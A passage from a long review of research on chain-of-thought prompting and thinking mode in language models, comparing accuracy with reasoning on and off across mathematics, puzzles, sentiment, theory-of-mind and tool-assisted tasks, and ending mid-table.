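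A model can fail at these tasks because it didn't learn a parallel method in training, even though one exists. He and colleagues tested this with two other sets of 60 operations. One, Z₆₀, works like a dial with 60 positions, so the order of the turns doesn't matter. The other, A₄ × Z₅, is more complicated but also has a solution of fixed depth. All three tasks are equally symbolic, since a table gives the result of every step.

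With 128 operations and no chain, the small transformers solved Z₆₀ but got only a quarter of the A₄ × Z₅ questions right. On A₅ they did no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. When trained only on final answers, they did no better than guessing even on Z₆₀ with eight operations. With a written chain, models solved A₅ at every length tested.

The same team gave these problems to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, describing each operation as a rotation of an object and including the full table of results. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3% on any of the three tasks, even with only four operations. With a chain of thought, the largest model got 62% right on A₅ with four operations and 29% with eight. Direct answering showed no visible difference between tasks whose steps had to happen in order and tasks whose steps didn't. The test made the parallel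 method somewhat harder to use, though, because the positions had arbitrary names and the model would have had to discover from the table that one of the tasks worked like a dial.

Another difference is that the theorems concern worst cases, while a benchmark reports an average over whichever questions it happens to include. To prove that no fixed-depth circuit solves a task, it is enough to show that each circuit fails on some inputs. He and colleagues point out that a circuit may still get nearly all the others right, so a model could score close to 100% without a chain.

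More steps don't always increase the gain, either. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, 2026) divide the effect of the steps into a benefit and a cost. In their example, a model that has seen only simple sums works out 7 × 26 as 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. The benefit is that each small question resembles the training data more than the original does. The cost is that a wrong intermediate answer changes every question that depends on it. This cost can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially, depending on how sensitive the later steps are to earlier errors. For short arithmetic problems, this explanation seems more plausible than a lack of depth.

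Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, argue that chain-of-thought helps more when every step uses the same rule. In their model, the network learns the rule by counting outcomes in the worked examples in its prompt. If all T steps follow one rule, each example shows it T times, so the network needs roughly 1/T as many examples. This saving disappears if every step has its own rule. The penicillin question involves two different kinds of step, finding a discoverer and finding a capital, so the theory fits the lack of gain on MuSiQue. But the theory applies to prompts with worked examples, and Sprague and colleagues tested MuSiQue without any.

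### Steps that a model can check

Another possibility is that chain-of-thought helps when the model can check its intermediate results. A step is checkable if a reader can tell whether it is right from the question and the earlier steps, without solving the whole problem again. For example, "140 + 42 = 182" is checkable, but "An upright cup would fill at a waterfall" isn't really, because the reader can only judge it by the same common sense that produced it.

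Checking could matter a lot in long chains. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time. If it noticed and corrected nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would get each step right 99% of the time, and its chance of completing 50 steps correctly would rise from about 0.5% to about 61%. Only a model that goes back over its work would benefit, so checkability may predict gains in thinking mode better than gains from a simple prompt. Questions about what characters in a story believe offer another test.

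Whether a grader can check a step also depends on how much the model writes. He et al. show that a grader that reads a chain in a single pass can check it only if each step follows by a shallow computation from the question and a limited number of earlier steps. If a chain for the cup problem jumps from the first swap to the fortieth, the grader has to redo the swaps in between.

The team also trained small transformers to write only some of the running results. On A₅, models that wrote every result reached 100% accuracy, while even those that wrote every second result did no better than guessing. Skipping results also makes each step harder to compute, so this gap doesn't show that checking matters. Other models that also had four layers could follow about 30 operations when trained differently, so the gap isn't good evidence of a depth limit either.

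### Questions on which the predictors disagree

School mathematics is symbolic, usually takes several steps in order, and lets the solver check each step, so benchmarks built from it can't show which of these properties matters. Questions like the ones below can separate them. In every row but the last, a parcel changes hands 12 times and the model has to name who ends up with it; the last row is a different kind of task. Each entry shows whether that property, taken alone, predicts a gain.

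| Question | Symbolic | Steps must be in order | Steps are checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel moves around a table: three seats left, five right, and so on | Gain | No gain | Gain |
| Each person has a named recipient: Ben always passes it to Carla | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Each person's recipient needs a judgement: Ben passes it to whoever would most enjoy a fishing magazine | No gain | Gain | No gain |
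| Which sentence in a long lease lets the tenant leave early? | No gain | No gain | Gain |

In the version with seats, a model could add up all the moves at once, so the order doesn't matter. The version with judgements has no agreed formal system, but working out who gets the parcel fifth requires knowing who had it fourth. The lease task needs no long sequence of steps, and the model can check any sentence it proposes against the text.

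An experiment would vary the number of handovers from one to 12 or more and keep the three parcel versions otherwise as similar as possible, including the people, the length of the text and the answer format. If the gain grows with the number of handovers for named recipients and judgements alike, order matters more than formality. If it grows only for seats and named recipients, the symbolic definition predicts the gain better. If it grows equally in all three, that would suggest the gain depends on the number of steps in the method the model has learned, whether or not a parallel shortcut exists.

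The experimenter would first have to measure accuracy on single handovers. If the model gets one judgement right 90% of the time and one named recipient right 99% of the time, chains of 12 would succeed about 28% and 89% of the time respectively, and the difference would come from accuracy on single handovers rather than from formality itself. The questions also need to be easy enough for the model to answer correctly when it reasons in writing, or they will have the same problem as the LSAT puzzles.

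To vary checkability separately, half the prompts could list people who never held the parcel, chosen so that a mistaken step usually leads to someone on the list. The model could then detect its mistake, although the steps would be the same. The list would also rule out some wrong answers for a model that answers directly, so the other half of the prompts would need a list that rules out just as many possible answers but omits the people a mistaken step would reach.

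## Where thinking mode helps, does nothing or does harm

Sprague and colleagues measured how much accuracy models without a thinking mode gain when prompted to write out their steps. A model trained to reason writes a much longer chain and often goes back to correct it, so thinking might help on tasks where a short chain made no difference. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this by running the same model with thinking on and off, or by comparing two closely related models. Mathematics and logic puzzles still gain the most, but thinking also raises accuracy on some tasks unlike mathematics. On a few tasks, written reasoning lowers accuracy.

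### What a model still writes with thinking off

Even with thinking off, models write out steps, and these are much longer on hard problems than on GSM8K. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, ran several models in both modes on hard puzzles and competition mathematics. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 1,501 tokens per problem with thinking off and 12,057 with it on, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 2,229 and 14,035. Thinking mode may improve far more on direct answers than on responses like these. When Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, required Qwen3.5-27B to answer at once, it solved only 46.7% of GSM8K.

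The labels "thinking" and "non-thinking" can also mislead. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a test of 38 models on 60 economics tasks, sorts models by whether they produce a separate stream of reasoning tokens, but warns that a model without one may still reason in its answer. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) report that the "non-thinking" setting for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 stops the reasoning from being recorded but doesn't prevent it. Yet the model picked the longest of several strings 43.25% of the time in that setting and 99.8% of the time in the thinking setting. Something other than thinking, perhaps the handling of the output, must explain most of that gap.

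A prompt gives even less control over whether a model reasons in steps. In a Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times with an instruction to answer directly and 25 times with one to think step by step. Among the five models without a thinking mode, the step-by-step instruction raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest rise, 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, was not significant. Many models wrote short chains even without an instruction, so asking for steps added little to their usual behaviour.

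For models trained to reason, the same change of prompt had little effect. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are almost no evidence of the value of thinking, because telling such models to answer directly doesn't reliably turn off their hidden reasoning, so they mostly reasoned whether or not the prompt asked them to.

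The repeated trials also showed that asking for steps can make a model less consistent, which an average score doesn't reveal. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model answered correctly all 25 times. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points when asked for steps, but Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2. A model that writes steps can reason differently each time, and may sometimes make a mistake on a question it would otherwise always get right.

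The gains on GPQA Diamond also strengthen the suspicion that a fault in the prompts or scoring hid any gain when Sprague and colleagues tested GPQA. But they don't show that chain-of-thought helps with science questions that need no mathematics, because many physics and chemistry questions require calculation and the report doesn't separate those from the rest.

### Easy, moderate and impossible problems

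The gain also depends on how hard a problem is for the model. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) varied the difficulty by changing the size of four puzzles. In one, Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

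The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a separate model built on the same base. It took 25 samples for each puzzle at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or slightly better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of moderate size, the thinking models did clearly better. On the largest, accuracy fell to zero with and without thinking, though the thinking models reached zero at slightly larger sizes.

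Two of these regimes arise partly because scores can't go above 100% or below zero. If a model solves nearly every puzzle without thinking, thinking can't add much, and if no amount of reasoning is enough, both scores are zero. The upper limit doesn't explain why thinking does worse on small puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found that the thinking models often reached the right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones.

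The collapse on large puzzles is harder to interpret. The token limit can't be the whole explanation, because the models failed well before they ran out of tokens, and near the point of collapse they used fewer thinking tokens as the puzzles got harder. The limit does matter for the largest puzzles. Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks takes at least 8,191 moves, and at eight tokens per move, the list of moves alone would exceed the 64,000-token limit, so we could learn nothing about reasoning from a score of zero at such sizes.

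The same team found a similar pattern in mathematics. They gave both versions of a model the same total number of tokens, so the version without thinking could make many short attempts, and they counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, the two versions did about equally well. The thinking version was ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 AIME. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the wider gap. The team suggests that the older problems may have been in the training data, which would help a model answer without much reasoning. Counting any success also overstates how useful the short attempts would be in ordinary use, where someone would have to know which attempt was right.

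Aggarwal and colleagues built two test sets to cover both ends of the range. The table shows accuracy in percent for four models that can run with or without thinking.

| Model | Easy, thinking off | Easy, thinking on | Hard, thinking off | Hard, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 89.0 | 93.8 | 6.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.9 | 98.1 | 14.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 96.9 | 98.3 | 18.9 | 55.5 |
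| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 32.1 | 58.3 |

The contrast is large, but the team selected the questions to produce it. The easy set has 1,460 questions. Most come from a language model, and the team kept those only if a model answered them correctly eight times out of eight. The hard set has 550 puzzles and 60 competition problems. For the puzzles, the team started with 100 kinds and kept the 11 on which the smallest Qwen3 in the table, with thinking on, beat the largest with thinking off by more than 10 points. This selection partly explains the large Qwen3's low scores without thinking. Claude Sonnet 4 was not used in the selection, so its gain of 26 points is better evidence, although it still comes from tasks on which thinking was known to help. Thinking may also help on the other 89 kinds of puzzle, since a tiny model could fail to beat one more than 100 times its size by that margin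 for many reasons.

On the easy set, thinking removed between 44% and 73% of these four models' few remaining errors. It used about 700 to 1,600 extra tokens for questions as simple as the length of a one-metre rod in centimetres, and few users would think the gain worth that many tokens. Still, Aggarwal and colleagues' description of thinking on this set as wasted effort that doesn't improve performance is too strong for these models.

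### Gains outside mathematics

Outside mathematics, thinking mode clearly helps models judge other models' answers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, with thinking on and off. Each RewardBench item has an instruction and two responses, one of them better, and the models saw every pair in both orders. Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 77.1% to 96.1% on the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. The gain was almost as large, from 60.1% to 78.8%, on difficult chat, where the worse response may look attractive or the difference may be subtle. On ordinary chat, the model already scored 95.1% without thinking, and gained one point with it.

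Thinking also made the verdicts more consistent. When the team swapped the order of the two responses, the 4B model kept its verdict 91.3% of the time with thinking on and 83.4% with it off. But the benefit depended on the model's ability. On difficult chat, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below the 50% that guessing would give, with thinking on or off.

On safety questions, thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy from 84.2% to 87.7%, while written grading criteria without thinking raised it to 95.3%. Judging a refusal means applying a policy, and a model that doesn't know the policy can't work it out by reasoning longer. The difficult-chat result extends the 2024 pattern, but it doesn't mean that thinking helps every kind of judgement equally.

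Sentiment analysis shows more directly how the gain changes with the task. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) tested seven models with 2 to 32 billion parameters whose thinking mode can be switched on or off. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, rated product reviews on a five-point scale, and assigned one of 27 emotions to short posts. The figures are differences in F1, a score that combines how many of each label's items a model finds with how often it is right when it applies that label.

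| Task | Labels | Average gain (points) | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | +0.5 | −0.9 to +2.1 |
| Product reviews | 5 | +0.5 | −10.2 to +12.2 |
| Emotions | 27 | +4.3 | −6.1 to +16.0 |

The prompt asked for the label and then an explanation, so with thinking off the models probably answered directly. That makes this comparison cleaner than most. On film reviews, there was little room for improvement because every model scored about 95% or more without thinking. There was plenty of room on emotions, and six of the seven models improved. Among the four Qwen3 models, the gain grew with size, from 1.1 points at 4 billion parameters to 6.9 at 32 billion. Magistral gained the most, 16 points, from a very low starting score of 22.0. Its gain was 8.8 points when each mode used its best number of worked examples.

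Huang and Wang measure a task's complexity by its number of labels and conclude that thinking helps more on more complex tasks. Their three datasets can't establish this, because they also differ in subject, length and style. Their account of the emotion task is still plausible. Telling disappointment from sadness can depend on several small cues, and a chain of thought lets the model weigh them one by one, although there are no formal rules for doing so.

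Thinking can help even when a question requires recalling only one fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, without a search engine, on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which need only one fact. Thinking raised accuracy for every model on both sets. The benefit was often larger when models had up to 100 attempts and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right, so thinking brought out answers that the model almost never gave without it. Questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning did not gain more than the others. This comparison is imprecise because there were few such questions, but it does not support the idea that thinking helps here by breaking the question into parts.

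To find out why, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Part of that gain could come from the thinking setting itself, which may have had more or better training than the off setting. But with thinking on, the repeated sentence also did better than a single "Let me think", so extra computation helped even without meaningful text. Real reasoning helped more, apparently because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the answer. When the team gave the model a list of those facts and turned thinking off, it recovered most of the gain. Reasoning chains that contained an invented fact were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

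Some reported gains can't be confidently credited to thinking. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), models trained to reason solved about 19% of 201 Japanese riddles, while other models solved about 9%. But the two groups contained different models, and newer models generally did better, so training data or size could explain much of the gap.

### Beliefs, common sense and spelling

Questions about what people in a story believe seem well suited to thinking, because a model can go back and check who saw what. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on three benchmarks of such questions in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. HiToM asks nested questions, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks an object is, with up to four levels of belief. ToMATO asks about the people in a conversation, and ToMBench covers a broad range of beliefs, desires and emotions. The table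 shows accuracy in percent for the two models they tested in both modes.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B, off | Qwen3 8B, on | Qwen3 32B, off | Qwen3 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 68.0 |
| ToMATO | 70.5 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| ToMBench | 67.4 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 |

Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning can make a model worse at these tasks, but their token limit may explain some of the losses more simply. They limited each response to 2,048 tokens where they could set a limit. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, Qwen3 8B spent an average of 1,588 tokens thinking about even easy questions. On HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. Many of those errors may have occurred because the limit cut off the reasoning before the model gave an answer.

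A further experiment fits this explanation. The team stopped Qwen3 8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer. Its accuracy on HiToM rose to 70.6%, well above its score in either mode, so thinking probably helps with nested beliefs as long as the model produces an answer. On ToMATO, the same cutoff brought Qwen3 32B to 72.8%, almost the same as with thinking off, which suggests that thinking has no effect there rather than doing harm.

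OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. This is evidence that extra thinking hurts, unless the output limit also covered o3's hidden reasoning, in which case high effort would have used up the limit more often. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. That doesn't by itself show that length causes errors, because harder questions lead to both longer chains and more mistakes. Experiments that set the length or the effort, as Gong and colleagues did, are more informative.

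There is less evidence on common sense. According to *BrainBench* (2026), thinking helps with questions where what a speaker wants differs from the literal meaning of the request. It can lower accuracy on trick questions about the scope of a phrase and on simple physical situations, possibly because further reasoning replaces a correct first answer with a wrong one. These gains and losses could cancel out, which would explain how a commonsense benchmark could show no average gain in 2024.

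Larni and colleagues found no consistent benefit from thinking mode on tasks about the letters in a word, even though these tasks are symbolic, every step is checkable, and a line of Python solves most of them. Gemma 4 31B scored about the same in both modes on four such tasks, but it was already close to 100%. Qwen3.6-27B had to say whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome, meaning it reads the same backwards. With no worked examples in the prompt, thinking raised the model's accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. With one example, thinking lowered it from 89.9% to 81.9%, and with four, from 95.2% to 88.6%.

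In the test with four examples, nearly all the extra errors with thinking on were palindromes that the model rejected. It recognised 90.75% of palindromes with thinking off and 77.25% with thinking on, and it made no mistakes on the other strings with thinking on. The difference is far too large to be chance. But the examples showed only answers, without reasoning, which may have led the model to cut its own reasoning short. Thinking helped when there were no examples, so the drop seems to come more from a conflict between the prompt and thinking mode than from reasoning making the task harder.

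### Tasks that reasoning makes worse

Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they think aloud or explain themselves. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six such tasks and found that chain-of-thought made models perform worse on three.

The best-known result comes from a test on artificial grammars, which used 100 sets of rules for generating strings of letters. For each set, the model saw 15 strings that followed the rules and had to say whether a new string did too. Half of the new strings had one letter changed. On a subset of 440 problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly and o1-preview scored 57.7%, which is the often-quoted drop of 36.3 points. Guessing would give 50%.

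The team couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so they used GPT-4o as its direct counterpart. OpenAI trained o1-preview differently, and that alone could change its score. The subset may also have favoured direct answering. GPT-4o scored 87.5% on the full set of 4,400 problems, and its score on a random draw of 440 separate questions would rarely differ from that by as much as 6.5 points.

Comparing the same model with and without chain-of-thought is sounder. On the full set, a chain-of-thought prompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 23.1 points, from 87.5% to 64.4%. Claude 3 Opus lost 8.0 points, Gemini 1.5 Pro 6.1 and Llama 3.1 70B 8.8, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 1.8. The prompt hurt several models, but the largest figure probably overstates the harm.

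A test of whether a task is symbolic might wrongly predict a gain here, because the strings come from a formal grammar. A program could check a string against the grammar's rules, but the prompt doesn't contain them. The model has to judge from 15 examples, which many different rules would fit. A model that answers directly can respond to the overall resemblance between strings, but one that writes a chain of thought tends to commit to a rule in words, and that rule may be wrong.

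The second task shows this more clearly. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, going through the list up to 15 times and receiving the correct answer after each guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. Earlier answers stayed in the prompt, so the model only had to look up the plate. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get the whole list right when answering directly, but 12.5 with chain-of-thought, where its accuracy stuck at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by using the unreliable feature. Chain-of-thought did as well as direct answering when the prompt firmly told the model to match licence plates, so the harm came from the rule the model wrote about in its reasoning.

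In the third task, models saw a face and had to find the same person among five pictures, all of which matched the same verbal description. Chain-of-thought lowered accuracy for all six models on a set of 500 problems. GPT-4o dropped from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%. Two weaker models scored below the 20% expected from guessing both with and without it, so their small losses mean little. The faces are hard to tell apart in words, since anything the model could easily write about one was true of the others.

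Chain-of-thought did not consistently harm performance on the remaining three tasks. People get worse at spotting a contradiction after they try to explain it away, but chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 53% to 94% on one set of such problems. It made no significant difference on a task about tilting glasses of water. When models had to choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features, chain-of-thought mostly helped, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 81% to 95% when the best apartment was clearly better. People struggle with that task because they can't remember all the features, but a model has the whole list in its prompt.

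Human difficulty is therefore a useful hint about where to look for harm, but an unreliable predictor of it. To test its value, Liu and colleagues drew 50 comparisons at random from those of Sprague and colleagues, and repeated this 100,000 times. No draw had an average loss as large as that of Liu and colleagues' own 50 comparisons. This result overstates the certainty, because their comparisons cover only six tasks and results on the same task tend to be correlated, but it does show that losses this large were rare on ordinary benchmarks.

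Reasoning also did less harm on film reviews than the largest reported loss suggests. Huang and Wang report a drop of up to 19.9 points, but this compares two different models, DeepSeek-R1 at 78.0 and DeepSeek-V3 at 97.9. With worked examples in the prompt, both scored 99.3, so R1 could do the task. Without examples, none of the seven models whose reasoning can be turned on and off lost more than 0.9 points with it on.

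Thinking can also do harm when a model reasons through a problem instead of using a tool. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with thinking on did a calculation in its reasoning and confidently gave a wrong answer. With thinking off, it passed the calculation to a code tool and got it right. These are examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

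### The effect of training on mathematics

Developers such as the Qwen Team train thinking largely on mathematics and code, so a weak result on other tasks could mean that the model was trained little in thinking about them. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Reasoning Matter?* by controlling the training. They had the largest Qwen3 model answer each of 1.6 million questions twice, with thinking on and with it off. They then trained separate copies of five small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one kind of answer or the other, and compared the copies on 12 benchmarks.

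After training on questions from many subjects, a 3-billion-parameter model that learned from thinking answers matched or nearly matched a 14-billion-parameter model that learned from ordinary ones. This was true in mathematics and on general tasks with open answers (reading comprehension and following instructions). On general multiple-choice questions, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. The ordinary answers could contain short explanations, so this again compares long chains with short ones.

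The team also trained models only on mathematics. Thinking answers then gave an advantage in mathematics from about 1.5 billion parameters upwards, on general multiple-choice questions only from 7 billion, and on general open-ended tasks only at 14 billion. So small models need training in other subjects before thinking helps there, while larger ones can carry over some of what they learn from mathematics. The models learned only by imitating a larger one, so the thresholds may differ for models trained by reinforcement learning.

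The result for open-ended tasks also supports the suspicion that the multiple-choice format hid some of the gain outside mathematics in 2024. However, according to Hugging Face's page for *Scale or Reason*, a later version of the study, training on thinking answers was the best use of a given amount of computation only on open-ended tasks and only for models with at least 7 billion parameters. Otherwise, it was better to train a larger model on ordinary answers.

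### How much of the 2024 pattern remains

Thinking still gives its largest gains in mathematics and symbolic puzzles of moderate difficulty, and it adds little to simple classification. Gains are also small on easy questions of any kind, but this is because models already score high on them without thinking, so it doesn't show that reasoning is useless for the subject.

The claim that chain-of-thought does almost nothing outside that core is no longer accurate. The best evidence against it is the gain of almost 19 points on difficult chat, because that test compares the same network with thinking on and off and leaves out mathematics and code. The gains in naming emotions and recalling facts also count against the claim, though they are smaller or harder to summarise in one figure. The gains in science are more tentative evidence until someone separates the questions that need calculation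 from those that don't.

It is still unclear whether reasoning helps with theory of mind, common sense and tasks about letters, mainly because length limits, worked examples and scoring can change whether it appears to help or hurt. It is well established that written reasoning hurts models from 2024 on a few tasks, but the evidence that it hurts models trained to reason is much weaker. A fair test would give the artificial grammars and the vehicle lists to a current model whose thinking can be fully turned off. The model would have to answer at once in one condition and would have enough tokens to finish reasoning in the other.

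## Planning, execution and the share of the gain that code captures

Chain-of-thought (CoT) helps most in mathematics and formal logic, where a program can do part of the work. Researchers can therefore have a model set up a problem and a program solve it, then compare the result with that of a model that does both steps using CoT.

Sprague and colleagues separated *planning*, which turns a question into a formal specification, from *execution*, which carries it out. In one of their examples from GSM8K, Courtney said there were 48 people, and Kelly said Courtney had overstated the number by 20%. The correct plan is to compute 48 / 1.2, because 48 is 1.2 times the true number, and executing it gives 40. A model that instead subtracts 20% from 48 has made a planning error and gets 38.4.

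Chen and colleagues read 198 answers marked wrong from their program-writing method on questions about financial tables, and found that planning had gone wrong in two ways. The model had assigned a wrong value to a variable in 47% of the answers, written the wrong calculation in 33%, and done both in 15%. The team judged the other 5% to be correct. None of the errors was in the arithmetic, because Python had done it.

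### Five ways to answer the same question

Sprague and colleagues compared five settings, all with worked examples in the prompt.

| Setting | What the model writes | How the answer is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Only the answer | The model answers at once |
| CoT | Steps in words, then the answer | The model works step by step |
| Plan + direct | A formal plan, then the answer | The model answers at once from its plan |
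| Plan + CoT | A formal plan, steps, then the answer | The model works through its plan step by step |
| Plan + tool | A formal plan | Python or Z3 runs the plan |

The plan was a Python program for mathematics and a set of formulas for logic, written for Z3, an automated theorem prover that can check whether a conclusion follows from given premises. When a tool couldn't run a plan, the team marked the answer wrong in mathematics and used a random guess in logic. In mathematics, the worked examples for the tool setting came from PAL, while those for the other two plan settings came from a different method, so the models may not have written equally good plans in all three.

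The team published full results for four models. The tables show accuracy in percent, and the last column shows the percentage of plans the tool couldn't run.

| Mathematics | Direct | CoT | Plan + direct | Plan + CoT | Plan + tool | Failed plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | | | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 12.5 | 56.2 | 10.6 | 45.0 | 59.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1 | 86.4 | 19.6 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 1.3 |
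| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.1 | 96.1 | 42.2 | 94.7 | 94.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8 | 94.2 | 39.3 | 92.0 | 90.5 | 1.5 |
| **GSM-Hard** | | | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 20.3 | 3.0 | 18.7 | 44.2 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 32.4 | 57.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.8 | 47.8 | 15.8 | 49.7 | 68.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.3 | 52.2 | 17.4 | 51.5 | 70.4 | 1.4 |

On GSM8K, a plan alone improved accuracy very little. The four models averaged 26.1% when they answered directly and 27.9% when they wrote a program and then had to state its result immediately. When they worked through the program step by step, they averaged 77.6%. This is the main evidence for the team's conclusion that chain-of-thought helps mostly with execution.

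The comparison shows that these models often couldn't get from a written plan to its result without more writing. It doesn't show that planning is worth 2 points and execution 50, because a correct answer needs both, and whichever is added second appears to produce nearly all of the gain. If the experiment had started by giving Python the bare question, the interpreter would have added nothing, and all of the gain would have appeared when the plan was added.

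Python did not beat chain-of-thought on GSM8K for three of the four models. Programs that failed to run can't explain this. Even if all of them had been correct, Llama 3.1 8B would have reached only 81.6%, compared with 86.4% for chain-of-thought. Since Python doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, these models must have set up some problems better in words than in code. Their own arithmetic was evidently accurate enough on GSM8K's small numbers that an interpreter could add little.

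On GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers than GSM8K, Python was ahead for every model, by 18 to 26 points. But average accuracy with Python fell from 81.3% on GSM8K to 60.1% on GSM-Hard. Python handles seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones, so something other than execution must have caused the drop.

One likely cause is that Gao and colleagues replaced numbers in the questions without checking that the new versions made sense. In one question, a bumper car rink has 75 cars in total, of which 9,318,738 are red, and the solver has to find the number of yellow ones. The chain-of-thought they print works through the arithmetic and arrives at about minus 56 million yellow cars.

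The answer key may also contain errors, because Gao and colleagues produced most of it with PAL's own programs. When a program answered the original question correctly, they put the new number into it and recorded the result as the new correct answer. But a program with faulty reasoning can give the right answer by coincidence. Wei and colleagues describe a problem in which a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes a percentage of the minutes instead of the points. It miscalculated the result as 6, but the expression equals 9, the correct answer. If the player had scored 4,000 points in the first half, the correct total would be 9,000, and the same expression would give 4,005.

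Gao and colleagues checked 25 programs by hand and found them all correct, so such coincidences are probably uncommon, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of around 10%. Any errors in the answer key would tend to favour PAL, because it might write the same faulty program again.

### Execution when the plan is given

The models in Sprague and colleagues' tests wrote their own plans, and some of those plans were wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution alone by giving the model the plan and all the facts it needed. Their prompt contained a dictionary that listed five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. The model then received some of the words, looked up their numbers and kept a running total.

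In one test, models received a single word per turn and had to give the new total immediately. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its attempts.

Small differences in per-step accuracy have large effects over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, its chance of success falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(*p*) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

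The real models did worse than a constant error rate would predict, because their accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Even with no mistakes in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the text did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the record contained more mistakes, except in models in thinking mode.

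Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could execute in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without chain-of-thought, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 in thinking mode managed over 2,100. R1 and V3 were trained differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the written steps. But better planning can't explain the improvement, because the prompt contained the whole plan. A short Python loop would add up the values of any number of these words without error.

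Sinha and colleagues interpret the collapse on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles the same way. In the tests by Shojaee and colleagues, models followed the correct procedure for many moves before they went wrong, which suggests they had the right plan but made an error while carrying it out.

### Where logic differs

ContextHub has deductive problems, which involve working out what follows from a set of premises, and abductive problems, which involve finding what would explain an observation. Sprague and colleagues used the easier level of both.

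| Logic | Direct | CoT | Plan + direct | Plan + CoT | Plan + tool | Failed plans |
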